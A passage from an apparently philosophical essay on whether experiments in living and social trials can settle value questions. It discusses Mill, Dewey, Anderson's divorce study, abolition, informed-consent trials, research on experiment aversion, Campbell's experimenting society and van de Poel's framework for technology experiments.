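An experimenter would also object that Mill had no comparison group and changed his measure of success along the way. At first he cared about the progress of reform, and later about whether he could enjoy sunshine, books and conversation. Experimenters choose an outcome variable in advance to prevent such changes. In the trial of home working at Ctrip, Bloom and Liang counted calls throughout and used the staff who stayed in the office to estimate what would have happened without home working.

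But someone who must judge by the same outcome until the end of a trial can't conclude that it was the wrong outcome to pursue. Ctrip's staff came closest to an experiment in living after the trial ended, when many home workers returned to the office because they had been lonely. Their loneliness couldn't be seen in the count of calls.

The American philosopher John Dewey built a theory of value around such changes of aim. In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), he distinguished between saying that something satisfies and saying that it is satisfactory. An employee who says that the shorter week satisfies her is reporting how she feels. If she says it is satisfactory, she is also predicting that it will go on satisfying her once she knows what it depends on and what it leads to. Dewey treated a value judgement as a hypothesis about what will prove satisfactory, which people test by acting on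 it and examining all the results, including those they did not intend.

Dewey thought that people could test their ends in this way as well as their means. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's story of villagers who first taste roast pork after a house burns down with pigs inside, and then keep burning down houses to get more. Someone who judges the pork without counting the loss of the house has misjudged how good it is. Once the villagers count that loss, they have a reason to want something different, such as pork cooked in an oven.

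In *Science and Moral Imagination*, Matthew Brown (2020) defends a recent version of this theory, in which value judgement is a form of empirical inquiry that also requires imagination. People have to think of possible courses of action and picture how each would affect everyone concerned before they can try one out.

### How a feeling can be evidence

Brown credits Anderson with many of his starting points. Anderson had already argued that evidence can support a value judgement even though no set of facts entails an "ought". In *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* (2004), she identifies emotional experience as one source of this evidence, provided that the feeling represents the world as being a certain way, is independent of the judgement it supports, and is open to correction by the facts.

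Her example is Diane, who goes into politics wanting and expecting to love it. Instead, she finds the backbiting dispiriting, feels compromised by what she has to do to raise money, and takes no joy in her legislative victories. Her misery therefore can't just reflect the values she started with, but it can still be mistaken. A colleague might persuade her that a victory that felt hollow had changed the terms of the whole debate, and in that case she ought to feel better about it.

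Sharyn Clough (2006) argues in *Getting to the Point* that Anderson could have left emotions out. In her view, people learn to call things "good" or "sexist" just as they learn to say that something conducts electricity, through dealing with the world and with other speakers. Value judgements are therefore empirical hypotheses, which experience can support or undermine directly. But two people who disagree about whether a wire conducts electricity can connect it to a bulb. If one of Diane's friends thinks that her misery is a reason to leave politics and another thinks that public duty matters more than enjoying one's work, it is hard to say what test would settle their disagreement. Anderson at least says what kind of experience would count, though the second friend may give it little weight.

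### A study of divorce

Anderson's main example is *Separating Together*, a 1997 study of divorce by the psychologist Abigail Stewart and four colleagues. Other researchers on divorce had often assumed that families do best when parents marry for life and live with their children. Those researchers compared families with and without a divorce to see whether divorce does harm.

Stewart's team were feminists who were unsure at first whether divorce mostly freed women from bad marriages or let men abandon them. They rejected the usual comparison between divorced and intact families because couples who divorce generally had worse marriages to begin with. It is like judging hospitals by whether people inside them are healthier than people outside. They also rejected it because they believed that different people thrive in different ways of life, which an average can hide. They therefore asked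 how members of divorced families differed from one another and how their lives changed over time.

These values influenced what the researchers measured. Like other researchers, they recorded illness, disturbed sleep, money and children's behaviour. But because they saw divorce as a possible opportunity as well as a loss, and believed that people have some authority to judge their own lives, they also asked how people felt about the changes. Seventy percent of the women thought their personalities had improved since the divorce. Many had less money than before but were pleased to control it themselves.

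Anderson argues that the team did not simply find what it wanted to find, because asking about gains does not guarantee that anyone will report them. The researchers also found their families through court records, which include people who cope well and people who cope badly. The psychologist Judith Wallerstein, who concluded that divorce scars children for life, drew her cases from a clinic, where people who cope badly are more likely to turn up. Anderson accepts that Wallerstein could start with the idea that divorce is a loss, but objects that her sample was bound to confirm it.

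One unwelcome result was that regular visits from their fathers seemed to make some children worse off. The researchers looked further and found that this happened when the parents were still fighting, presumably because each visit led to another argument. They then noticed that they had looked further into a finding they disliked but not into one they liked, that divorced mothers were better adjusted if they worked full-time. When they analyzed that finding too, it held only for mothers who had worked before the divorce. Those who had been at home did worse if they took a job.

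Anderson concludes from this case that the use of values in research is legitimate only if they do not "drive inquiry to a predetermined conclusion". Researchers may use their values to choose questions, concepts and methods, but the evidence has to determine the answers.

Brown thinks the usual way of separating these roles is too strict. Mariko Nihei describes his objection to the rule that evidence must always take priority over values in a Japanese article on feminist philosophy of science. The rule is meant to prevent wishful thinking. But if value judgements rest on experience too, a well-supported one may be a good reason to recheck a surprising result. Stewart's team did this with the fathers' visits and learned something, though it might have misled itself if it had not also rechecked the result it welcomed.

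The study could not test every value it relied on. The team assumed that people's feelings about their lives are evidence of how well those lives are going. Someone who thinks marriage vows are binding regardless of feelings could accept all the results without changing their mind. The team also made no comparison with couples who stayed together, so the 70 percent figure does not show that those women would have been worse off if they had stayed married.

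Anderson replies that experience can be evidence even against something people value for its own sake. One mother in the study had believed that a proper family includes firm parental authority. After her divorce she had no other adult with whom to "meet the adventure" of life, and the old arrangement stopped making sense to her. She began to involve her children more in decisions, but took care not to treat them as adults. The team found that mothers did better in families with looser roles like these, and the children did no worse. Anderson takes the mother's change of mind as evidence that strict authority was not good in itself for a family in her position. A traditionalist could answer that she had only got used to something worse.

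### When the life changes the judge

The traditionalist has a point, because people often come to like what they are used to. Schliesser's main subject is Robert Owen, who ran the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland and presented the village as an experiment. Owen housed and educated his workers, raised the age at which children started work, and made large profits. He believed he had proved principles that apply to "all times, persons, and circumstances". But the villagers' children were taught those principles from an early age, so they could have grown up to approve of life in New Lanark because of the teaching, even if the principles were wrong.

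Mill's experience is better evidence than that of Owen's villagers, because he had been through a similar training and his feelings went against it. Feelings are generally stronger evidence when people did not expect, want or learn to have them. This is only a rough guide, since some people react against whatever they are taught.

Mill later argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer. This rules out judges who know only one of the pleasures, but it doesn't make the remaining judges neutral. Someone who has spent years learning to love poetry may no longer be able to enjoy a simple game as other people do.

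Anderson's standard has a similar weakness, since a false theory may be compelling and help someone recover. Mill compared his mood in 1826 to that of people about to convert to Methodism. If he had picked up a book of sermons instead of Marmontel's memoirs, he might have recovered just as well and concluded that his trouble had been sin. He would then have had an explanation of his crisis and recovery that he found compelling but that contradicted the one in his *Autobiography*.

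Pragmatists, as followers of Dewey are called, can reply that one life was never meant to settle the question. Muldoon (2015), in *Expanding the justificatory framework of Mill's experiments in living*, looks instead to experiments by many different people and groups. Schliesser notes that for Muldoon this process goes on indefinitely, with rival views always in competition. If people with very different upbringings try a way of life and most of them give it up for similar reasons, their upbringings are unlikely to explain the result. This variety partly substitutes for a comparison group, but people choose which lives to try, and those who choose a life may be the ones it suits.

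Pragmatists can also point out that the first makers of thermometers had no independent standard either. But those makers agreed on what a thermometer was for. People who disagree about what a life is for may draw opposite lessons from the same trial, as happened in one of the largest social changes of the nineteenth century.

### The abolition of slavery

In the previous section, Cohen could say that a slave-owning society was wrong, but not how people living in it would find that out. Anderson offers an answer. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, she opens a lecture on the subject with John Newton, the slave trader who wrote "Amazing Grace". Newton was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade at the time. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, once abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

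Like Newton, Britain needed more than private reflection to turn against slavery. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how campaigners petitioned Parliament and boycotted sugar grown by slaves, while enslaved people across the Atlantic resisted. Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833.

Every society that abolished slavery, including Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, had to try out some system of free labour. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, regards these systems as experiments in living. They could test what defenders of slavery had commonly predicted, that freed people would not work unless forced to. Anderson argues that people are more likely to correct their moral biases when everyone affected can help to set up such an experiment and interpret its results.

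Jamaica shows why it matters who interprets the results when people try out a new way of living. Freed people first had to work without pay as "apprentices" to their former owners. When that ended in 1838, many left the estates to farm plots of their own, and sugar production fell steeply. A planter who judged free labour by the sugar crop could call it a failure, while a family growing its own food could take the same figures as a sign that people were at last able to leave. Freed people also fought over the terms of their work, and Anderson argues that these struggles were critical in shaping how their societies understood freedom, so the participants were helping to decide what the experiment was about while it was going on.

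Historians may doubt that evidence changed many minds. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown traces the start of the British antislavery campaign in the late 1780s to circumstances created by the American Revolution. If people turned against slavery because of a war, their change of mind is not in itself a reason to think they were right. Anderson can reply that the evidence is how the predictions turned out, whatever led people to test them.

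A harder objection is that no result could have shown slavery to be just. Slavery would still have been unjust if emancipation had left everyone poorer and few freed people had wanted to work. But the test could refute excuses for slavery, such as the belief that freed people could not run their own lives. This is a smaller achievement than discovering a principle of justice, but it may have been the one that mattered in practice. Most people who needed an experiment to see that slavery was wrong had an interest in not listening to the enslaved, who hardly needed one.

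### Experiments at someone else's expense

Mill could freely recommend experiments in living because he limited them to people who take the risk themselves. In *Moral Experiments* (2023), Rio Popper and Kaarel Hänni ask what happens without this limit. They distinguish an experiment in living, which might test whether people like you are happier in a certain profession, from a moral experiment, which tests whether an action is wrong. In their example, you normally lie to your friend Alice when she asks about an unflattering dress, but this time you tell her the truth. She is a little hurt and changes her clothes, as you predicted. But you don't feel that you have wronged her, and you become less sure that honesty would be wrong in such cases.

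People who favor trying out ways of living think real cases can reveal things that imagined ones do not. In one experiment, some people believed they were deciding whether to give one mouse an electric shock to spare five others, while other people only imagined the choice. Those who believed the choice was real were more likely to give the shock. This suggests that people judge differently when the consequences seem real, but it doesn't suggest that they judge better.

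A moral experiment carries a real risk of wronging someone, which Mill's experiments in living can avoid. You have much to learn about whether an action is wrong only if there is a fair chance that it is. Popper and Hänni argue that the risk is often worth taking because what you learn will improve your later decisions. They admit that this defence depends on there being later decisions, so if you were going to die straight after advising Alice, you should not experiment on her. They conclude that society should encourage moral risk-taking in new fields such as gene editing and artificial intelligence, and should punish pioneers relatively lightly for their mistakes.

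But Alice bears the harm while you learn from it, and you are supposed to judge from your own feelings whether you have wronged her. Newton's career is a reason to distrust that way of judging. He took part in the slave trade for years, and if feeling no guilt were a good sign that an action is permissible, he would have had plenty of evidence that the trade was permissible. He needed to hear from other people, above all from those he had transported.

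Anderson's requirement that everyone affected should take part would help here. Alice could say whether she had been wronged, and she might have agreed beforehand that her friends should always be honest with her. A pragmatist could treat the requirement itself as a lesson from experience, since people who experimented on others without asking them have so often misjudged what they were doing. But you would have to decide whether to ask Alice before you had any result from the experiment to guide you.

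## Can an experiment show whether experimenting on people is ethical?

Suppose the firm that shortened the office week never asked its teams whether they wanted to be part of a lottery. An employee complains that it should have, and the managers propose to settle the question with another trial. They will ask half the teams for their agreement beforehand and tell the other half nothing. After six months, they will compare the two halves on stress, trust in management and resignations. If the figures are the same, they will conclude that the firm doesn't need to ask.

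The employee could accuse the managers of arguing in a circle, and there are three different circles she might have in mind.

### Three circles

The managers have to choose what to record, and this leads to the outcome circle:

1. To learn whether a way of experimenting on staff is ethical, the managers must record something, such as stress or trust.
2. The result bears on ethics only if stress and trust are part of what makes the treatment of staff right or wrong.
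3. No figure for stress or trust can establish that, so the managers have to assume it.

Even if everyone agreed on what to record, the managers would face the permission circle:

1. The new trial is also an experiment on the staff.
2. The managers may run it only if they may experiment on people in this way, including the people they don't ask.
3. They are running the trial to find that out, and they will have no result until it is over.

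Someone who lies or tells the truth to a friend to learn which is wrong has the same problem. The effects circle comes from what a trial compares:

1. A trial compares what happens after one procedure with what happens after another.
2. If the staff have a right to be asked, a manager who doesn't ask has already wronged them, whatever happens next.
3. So both halves could have the same scores although the firm has wronged one of them.
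4. To conclude from equal scores that nobody was wronged, the managers must assume that only effects matter, which the employee denies.

Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* describes an experiment that Facebook ran with scientists at Cornell University. The researchers randomly assigned 700,000 users to a week of news feeds with slightly more positive language, slightly more negative language, or no change, to learn whether the users' own emotions would follow. A user who thinks Facebook should have asked her first would have the same complaint whether or not her mood changed.

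### Campbell's experimenting society

Donald Campbell, the psychologist who warned that people corrupt the indicators they are judged by, ran into all of these difficulties when he imagined a society that learns by experiment. His *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, written in 1971, describes a society that would try out solutions to its recurrent problems, measure the results in several ways, and move on to something else when a reform failed. It would prefer trying a programme to commissioning a long study of the problem. It would also be honest about its failures, open its records to critics, let different regions try different things, and value each person's well-being and preferences equally. Since the experimenting would never end, Campbell thought that each step had to be an improvement in its own right and that nobody could excuse a bad method by pointing to a perfect society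 in the future.

Campbell observed that researchers get the clearest results when they have complete control over people, as in a prison or an army, and when those people don't know that others are getting different treatment. Janousek, a critic, had complained that random assignment made citizens into "subjects" in both the psychologist's and the monarch's sense. Campbell largely agreed. Forcing people into a treatment violates the ideals of equality and voluntary participation, and disguising the experiment violates honesty. He concluded that policy experiments should not use any procedure that would be unacceptable in ordinary government, even if the evidence was weaker as a result.

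Asking people for consent does weaken an experiment. Campbell suggested randomising invitations instead of treatments, as a researcher named Stapleton had done by offering a lawyer to a random sample of arrested juveniles. Only 60 percent accepted. Those who accept may differ from those who don't, so the fair comparison is between everyone invited and everyone not invited. If the lawyer lowered the conviction rate by 20 percentage points among those who accepted and made no difference to the rest, this comparison would show a fall of only 12 points. Campbell also considered recruiting volunteers who agreed in advance to accept whatever the lottery gave them, but the losers would then know what they had missed, and their disappointment might affect the results.

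Campbell wanted researchers to study why the public dislikes lotteries. Administrators told him that random assignment felt like "playing god", but relying on their own imperfect judgement did not. Campbell found this backwards, since people once used lotteries to leave a decision to God. When the University of Illinois chose at random among highly eligible applicants, newspapers across the country criticised it, largely because people thought places should go to the most deserving. Campbell called some of these reactions irrational but suspected that they all contained a "hidden kernel of truth". He pointed out, for example, that a lottery is a fair way to share out something scarce, but that an organisation able to run one could usually have given the treatment to the losers too.

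Campbell left part of the outcome circle to politicians and voters. Social scientists would report what a programme had done, and politicians and voters would decide how to weigh conflicting results. If job training raised incomes but kept parents away from their children, the researcher would publish both figures without saying which mattered more. This modest role keeps scientists from presenting their values as findings, but it doesn't make the experimenting society neutral. Campbell said that it had a "method ideology, not a content ideology", but at once admitted that this was too simple, because the society's requirements rule out many forms of government.

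The permission circle troubled Campbell more. He asked the people planning the experimenting society to be the first to reject it if it was unworkable or undesirable and "if this can be ascertained in advance of trying it". That is an odd request from someone who held that nobody can be certain in advance, but it makes sense if some faults, such as how far officials would distort the figures, can be known only by trying, while others, such as the deception in a disguised experiment, are clear from the plan. Campbell kept revising the essay for years, and AcaWiki's *The Experimenting Society*, a summary of the version published in 1998, reports that he ended by recommending "organized skepticism" towards his own idea until its problems had been solved.

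### Trials of consent

Medical researchers have run experiments on consent itself. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) describes the largest such experiment at the time. It took place inside START, an international trial that tested when people with HIV should begin treatment by assigning some to start at once and others to wait. Everyone had to sign a consent form before joining, and the researchers randomly gave 77 clinics a standard form of 5,927 words and another 77 a concise one of 1,821 words. People answered a survey straight after signing. The main question was how the researchers would decide who started early, and the right answer was by a random method like flipping a coin.

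| | Standard form | Concise form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knew that chance would decide | 82.0% | 80.2% |
| Typical score on 16 questions about the study | 13 | 13 |
| Satisfied with how they learned about the trial | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Said they could have refused to join | 88.3% | 83.2% |
| Found the form too long | 19.2% | 10.7% |

The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the concise form unless it might lower understanding of the lottery by more than 7.5 percentage points. After adjusting for differences between clinics, they estimated that the form raised understanding by 0.75 points. At the unfavourable end of the margin of error, it lowered understanding by less than four points. Only the last difference in the table was statistically significant.

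If consent matters for its effects, the result is good news, because people who read 4,000 fewer words understood as much, were just as satisfied and complained less. But if a person has a right not to enter an experiment without knowing what she is agreeing to, it matters little that the two forms did equally well, because 796 of the 4,229 people who took the survey signed without knowing that chance would decide their treatment. Nearly everyone was satisfied, but people can be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood. On this view the trial compared two inadequate procedures. Others think the right is only to receive the information and be free to refuse, in which case both forms may have respected it. The survey can't show which version of the right people have.

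These views differ more when researchers consider asking for less explicit consent. *Ethical issues in implementation research* describes a randomised trial in which some patients with angina had to opt in to a study that involved visiting a clinic, while others were included unless they opted out. In the opt-in group 38 percent came, compared with 50 percent in the opt-out group, who were also in poorer health. Asking people to volunteer had therefore left out some of the sickest patients, whom doctors most needed to learn about. For someone who cares only about effects, that is a strong argument for the opt-out method. Someone who thinks silence isn't agreement can accept the figures and still say that the researchers weren't entitled to the extra patients, although those patients did choose to come to the clinic.

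The effect may also be smaller than that trial suggests. In *Behavioral Economic Framing for Enrollment and Retention of Patients*, a trial of home blood-pressure monitoring, 33.9 percent of patients consented when they had to opt in and 37.5 percent when they had to opt out, a difference that chance could easily explain. The review *Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials* estimates that opt-out consent raises recruitment by 19 percentage points, but it bases this on a single study of 152 people and rates the certainty of the evidence as low.

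These trials also needed permission. Both START forms, which were themselves being tested, stated that people were taking part in a study of consent forms and could skip the survey. A form that explained things poorly may therefore have explained this study poorly too. Grady and colleagues could go ahead because ethics committees had already judged both forms acceptable.

Such committees also limit what researchers can find out. They often restrict tests of much easier consent forms on real patients and insist on adding standard wording. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, therefore asked 334 members of a survey panel to imagine that they were patients considering a stroke study. The team told them that it was testing their understanding, but not that there were three forms. People who read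 a 14-page form in plain language answered 79.3 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 65.7 percent for the original 21-page form and 69.3 percent for a three-page version. It is uncertain whether real patients, who have more at stake, would show the same pattern, partly because the rules that protect them restrict such tests.

### Do people object to experiments as such?

Many researchers have recently taken up Campbell's proposal to study objections to randomisation. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that he printed the precautions on every doctor's badge, others that he put up posters, and others that he randomly assigned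 patients to one or the other to see which worked better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants rated the badges 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

In the four studies where the researchers sorted participants' comments, 18 percent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a policy made that complaint, though nobody had asked the people affected by the policy either.

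Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that such averages can mislead. If 30 percent of guests can't eat dairy and a different 30 percent can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30 percent, but a lottery between them is unacceptable to 60 percent, even though none of these guests dislikes lotteries. They therefore compared the experiment with the policy each person liked less. Since nobody in the original studies had rated both policies, they paired ratings from different people, using new data to estimate how closely one person's two ratings would agree. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the experiment averaged 3.48 and the less-liked policy 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They also objected that only the people reading about the hospital experiment learned that the director had two life-saving measures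 and was withholding one from each patient. In six studies of their own, reported in *Critical condition*, people accepted a company's experiment whenever they accepted every policy in it, even if the experiment involved deception and no consent.

Some of the original team then had the same people rate both policies and the experiment. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) found aversion to the experiment in four of five scenarios, by the critics' own test.

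| Scenario | Policy each person rated lower (average) | Experiment (average) | Ranked the experiment best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital safety reminders | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% |
| Blood-pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% |

About a quarter of all participants called the experiment inappropriate without calling either policy inappropriate, so the dessert example can't be the whole explanation. But the last column suggests that "aversion" is too simple a word. For the drugs, the experiment was most participants' favourite, yet it had the lowest average rating because those who disliked it disliked it a lot.

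Later researchers have disagreed about how general the effect is. In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, Mažar (2023) reported work with two colleagues that reproduced the original result but mostly failed to find it in six altered versions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the altered versions changed too many things at once, including the number of hospitals and the number of ratings, to tell why the effect had disappeared. They added that the effect did appear on some of the new measures.

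People's support for an experiment also depends on how they are asked about it. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans how a programme should encourage poor households to replace old refrigerators. When asked which option was morally most appropriate, 39 percent picked a randomised experiment over giving everyone the same treatment. When other participants were asked what they would choose, 61 percent picked the experiment. In another group, each person's vote had a chance of deciding what happened to 200 real households, and 72 percent voted for the experiment. Chlond and colleagues conclude that people weigh their moral objections against the value of the information. That may be right, but the voters could also earn money later by predicting how the households would behave, and the households had no vote.

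A researcher who wants to report that the public accepts experiments can ask people what they would choose, while one who wants to report that the public objects can ask what is moral. Both would be honest measurements, and the data don't determine which of them an ethics committee should care about. Even a settled figure wouldn't show whether experiments are wrong, just as a poll couldn't show whether slavery was just.

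Meyer and colleagues suggest that many objectors are inconsistent. If a hospital may either put up posters or print badges without asking patients, it is puzzling that it should have to ask before doing one for half of them and the other for the rest. This is a good argument but not an experimental finding, and objectors could also become consistent by demanding more consultation about policies instead of less about experiments. The two cases may also differ. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* records the objection that a trial treats equal people unequally, which is hard to justify to two equally poor households when only one gets the money. In trials in Kenya and South Africa, some of those left out did see the division as unfair. Researchers can measure resentment because it is an effect of the trial, but the objection to unequal treatment would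 remain even if the household that lost never found out.

Meyer and colleagues tested whether inequality explains the reaction. In one scenario, patients at a walk-in clinic get drug A or drug B depending on which doctor is free, so chance already decides their treatment. People still rated a deliberate experiment lower than this arrangement, though the gap was about 30 percent smaller, and it shrank much further when the team repeated the study on another survey platform. Unequal treatment therefore seems to explain at most part of the objection. Some people may also mind being used to produce knowledge, and a rating scale can't measure whether that objection is justified.

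### Which circles are vicious?

Some circular reasoning is unavoidable. Nobody can show that human senses are reliable without using them. When a man who doubts his eyesight reads an eye chart, the optician uses her own eyes to check his answers. The philosopher William Alston called arguments like this epistemically circular, because the person arguing has to trust a source of belief to defend it. Such an argument won't persuade anyone who distrusts all perception. A fortune-teller could also defend a crystal ball this way, by asking it whether it is accurate.

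We still have more reason to trust perception than the crystal ball, because we can use perception to find its own errors. A straight stick looks bent in water, but feeling along it shows that it is straight. An experiment in research ethics can likewise show that a researcher's practice fails her own standard. For example, she may think secrecy is acceptable because it does no harm, then discover that her participants feel betrayed and stop trusting doctors.

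But the comparison with the senses helps only up to a point. Almost everybody relies on their senses, so an argument that depends on them leaves out only an extreme sceptic. The employee who thinks the firm should have asked, however, is applying a standard as ordinary as the managers'. If the trial records only stress and trust, it can't settle whether her standard or theirs is the right one.

Moral philosophers often defend another kind of circular reasoning. In 1955 Nelson Goodman argued that people justify rules of logic by checking them against inferences they accept, and justify particular inferences by checking them against the rules, changing whichever they are less willing to keep. Rawls applied the idea to justice and named its goal reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and her judgements about cases support one another. Suppose a doctor believes that nobody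 should be in an experiment unless they have agreed to it, but also thinks it would be right to compare two emergency drugs on people whose hearts have stopped, who can't agree to anything. She might revise her judgement and give up the trial, or revise her principle to cover only people able to answer and decide that others need a different safeguard.

Experiments can inform this process. If the doctor trusted signed forms because she thought people who signed them knew what would happen, START gives her a reason to reconsider. But with this method, people can also make bad principles and bad judgements consistent with each other, as defenders of slavery could. Considering more people's judgements, especially those of the people who bear the risk, makes this less likely.

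The outcome circle is therefore harmless among people who share a standard. If the managers and the employee agreed that only stress mattered, they could run a trial to find out whether asking reduced it. The circle becomes a problem when someone offers the result as proof of the standard, or uses it against a person who holds a different one.

If only experiments could give permission for experiments, the managers would need a third trial to justify the second and a fourth to justify the third, and none could ever begin. They can avoid this problem if some trial is permissible on other grounds. For example, they could ask for volunteers, explain everything, test two ways of asking, and use what they learn in the next trial. But they can't wait for a good result and then claim that it gave them permission all along. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something wrong, and so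 has a company that secretly tests a drug on its staff, even if nobody falls ill.

Recording more effects doesn't make it less circular to judge an experiment's ethics by its effects. The managers could ask staff whether they felt wronged, but people can be mistaken about whether they have been wronged. The managers could also record whether they asked staff for consent. That is relevant, but they don't need a trial to find it out, because they decided it when they wrote the plan. A reader of the plan can therefore object to a lack of consent before there are any data.

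### Correcting a premise

Experiments can still change what people ought to do, because moral arguments usually have factual premises. Before the START study, a cautious ethics committee might have argued as follows:

1. Researchers should not make consent forms more convenient at the cost of people's understanding.
2. Shorter forms lower people's understanding.
3. So researchers should not shorten the forms.

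Grady and colleagues' results count strongly against the second premise, at least for forms like theirs, so the committee should drop the conclusion. It can do this without changing its mind about what consent is for. If Emanuel and colleagues' results hold up, and a plain 14-page form does inform patients better than the usual 21-page one, the first premise becomes a reason to rewrite the form.

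The committee supplied the first premise, and neither trial tested it. Even measuring understanding depends on judging what people need to know. Grady and colleagues made the lottery their main question, while Emanuel and colleagues gave one point for each of 14 answers, so a mistake about a serious risk counted the same as any other. A patient who cares mainly about side effects might want different scoring.

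The same kind of correction is possible for attitudes to experiments. Pearson, an education company, drew criticism when the media reported that it had randomly given some schools software with encouraging messages and others a version without them. According to Meyer and colleagues, students who didn't get the messages attempted more problems. Anyone who defended the messages because they thought students would work more now has a reason to give them up. Meyer and colleagues also call the encouraging version inferior, but that judgment relies on a standard for what the messages should achieve. A teacher who hoped they would make anxious children less miserable would want to know whether they did before agreeing.

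### Where the standards come from

A trial can't establish that it is itself ethical, so researchers use outside standards such as consent and independent review. Consent directly answers the person who objects that nobody asked her. In independent review, a committee with no stake in the result reads the plan before the trial begins, when a wrong in the design can be seen and still avoided. The studies of people's aversion to experiments needed such a ruling too. Heck and colleagues' review board exempted their anonymous online surveys and did not require informed consent.

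Doctors also require equipoise, which is genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. Meyer and colleagues note that many ethicists would condemn a trial that assigned people to a treatment known to be worse than the care they could get elsewhere. When START began, experts did not know whether early treatment for HIV did more good than harm in people whose immune systems were still strong, so the researchers were not knowingly giving worse care to those assigned to wait. In 2015 the interim results showed that early treatment was better, and the investigators offered it to everyone. The results could determine when the trial had to change only because the researchers had already accepted that nobody should keep receiving the worse treatment for the sake of more data.

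Equipoise, or uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better, doesn't make consent unnecessary, because consent lets patients act on what they care about. When surgeons compared removing a whole breast with removing only the tumour, they may have had no idea which would save more lives, but many women would still have had a strong preference.

These safeguards suit trials with a list of participants. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, asks what should replace them when a society tries out a new technology whose effects nobody can predict. Individual consent fails here because engineers often can't identify everyone a technology will affect. Even if they could, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however great the benefit to others, because some risks, such as an explosion at a chemical plant, fall on a whole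 neighbourhood at once. People also can't give informed consent to dangers that are still unknown.

Van de Poel went back to the principles behind consent. He sorted the articles of three codes for research on people under four principles from medical ethics, and almost all of them fitted. The codes were the Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments, the Declaration of Helsinki, and the American Common Rule. But the Nuremberg Code contained nothing specific about justice, which the later codes cover at length, so even the principles seem to have developed as people reflected on more cases. He then rewrote the rules as 16 conditions for trying new technology on society.

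| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions |
| --- | --- |
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor the results while protecting privacy; be able and willing to change or stop; contain the risks; scale up gradually; stay flexible and avoid getting locked in; don't weaken society's ability to recover |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
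| Respecting autonomy | Inform people; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let people influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Leave out vulnerable people, protect them, or make sure they benefit especially; share risks and benefits fairly; reverse any harm or, failing that, compensate for it |

The conditions deal with the permission circle sensibly. Engineers must learn what they can in laboratories before involving the public, then start small, so that each stage builds on what they learned from a less risky one. Monitoring can show whether they are containing the risks, but not whether a vote is an acceptable substitute for each person's consent. Van de Poel recognizes that a majority might sacrifice a few people for the general good, and he relies on the remaining conditions about autonomy and justice to prevent it. Some of these will be hard to meet.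 For example, pedestrians can't withdraw from streets full of self-driving cars, even though drivers can decline to buy one.

Even a council that met every condition would have to decide what counts as a benefit. If it were considering a trial of driverless buses, passengers might ask it to count shorter waits, drivers to count lost jobs, and parents to count how safe their children felt on the way to school.

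## If data do not choose the definition, who should?

Suppose the council runs its trial of driverless buses and announces that they benefit the town. A driver who has lost his job could ask what it means by "benefit". The council could publish the figures for waiting times and jobs and let readers decide which count as benefits. It could instead defend its own definition, or it could have asked the town for one before the trial began. Philosophers of science have argued for versions of all three approaches, mostly with well-being as their example.

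### Claims that mix facts and values

Researchers who report that long commutes go with lower well-being need data about people and their journeys. They also need a view about what well-being is. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls such a statement a mixed claim, and defines it by two conditions:

1. It is an empirical hypothesis about a cause or a statistical relation.
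2. The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement. (Prudential judgements are about what is good for the person concerned.)

A researcher may make the judgement knowingly, by choosing the measure she thinks best reflects well-being. Or she may use a life-satisfaction questionnaire because everyone in her field does, adopting a judgement the field's founders made. Either way, she makes mixed claims.

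Alexandrova distinguishes mixed claims from other ways that values affect science. A transport ministry may fund research on commuting because it values knowledge and cares about commuters. It may forbid researchers to track people's phones without permission. The data may fit two explanations equally well, that commuting makes people miserable or that miserable people end up with long commutes, and a researcher's politics may influence which one they accept. The ministry may demand stronger evidence for a finding if an error would have serious consequences. A researcher who hates driving may falsify the figures. All of this could also happen in a study of whether long commutes wear out tyres, but the result would not be a mixed claim, because judging whether a tyre is worn doesn't require a view about the good life.

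A definition of well-being also limits what researchers can discover. If they use life-satisfaction questionnaires, they can never find that a constant complainer is living well, and if they measure only pleasant feelings, they can never find that a tortured artist is, even if she warmly endorses her own life. Some philosophers say that moral and political values should not influence which hypotheses scientists accept, and by that standard every mixed claim looks like wishful thinking. Alexandrova proposes a weaker rule, that researchers may use values to choose their measures, their methods and the amount of evidence they require, but not after that. A hedonist may decide that well-being is pleasant feeling, but she must then accept whatever the commuters report. Anderson reached much the same view from her study of research on divorce.

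### Nagel's proposal

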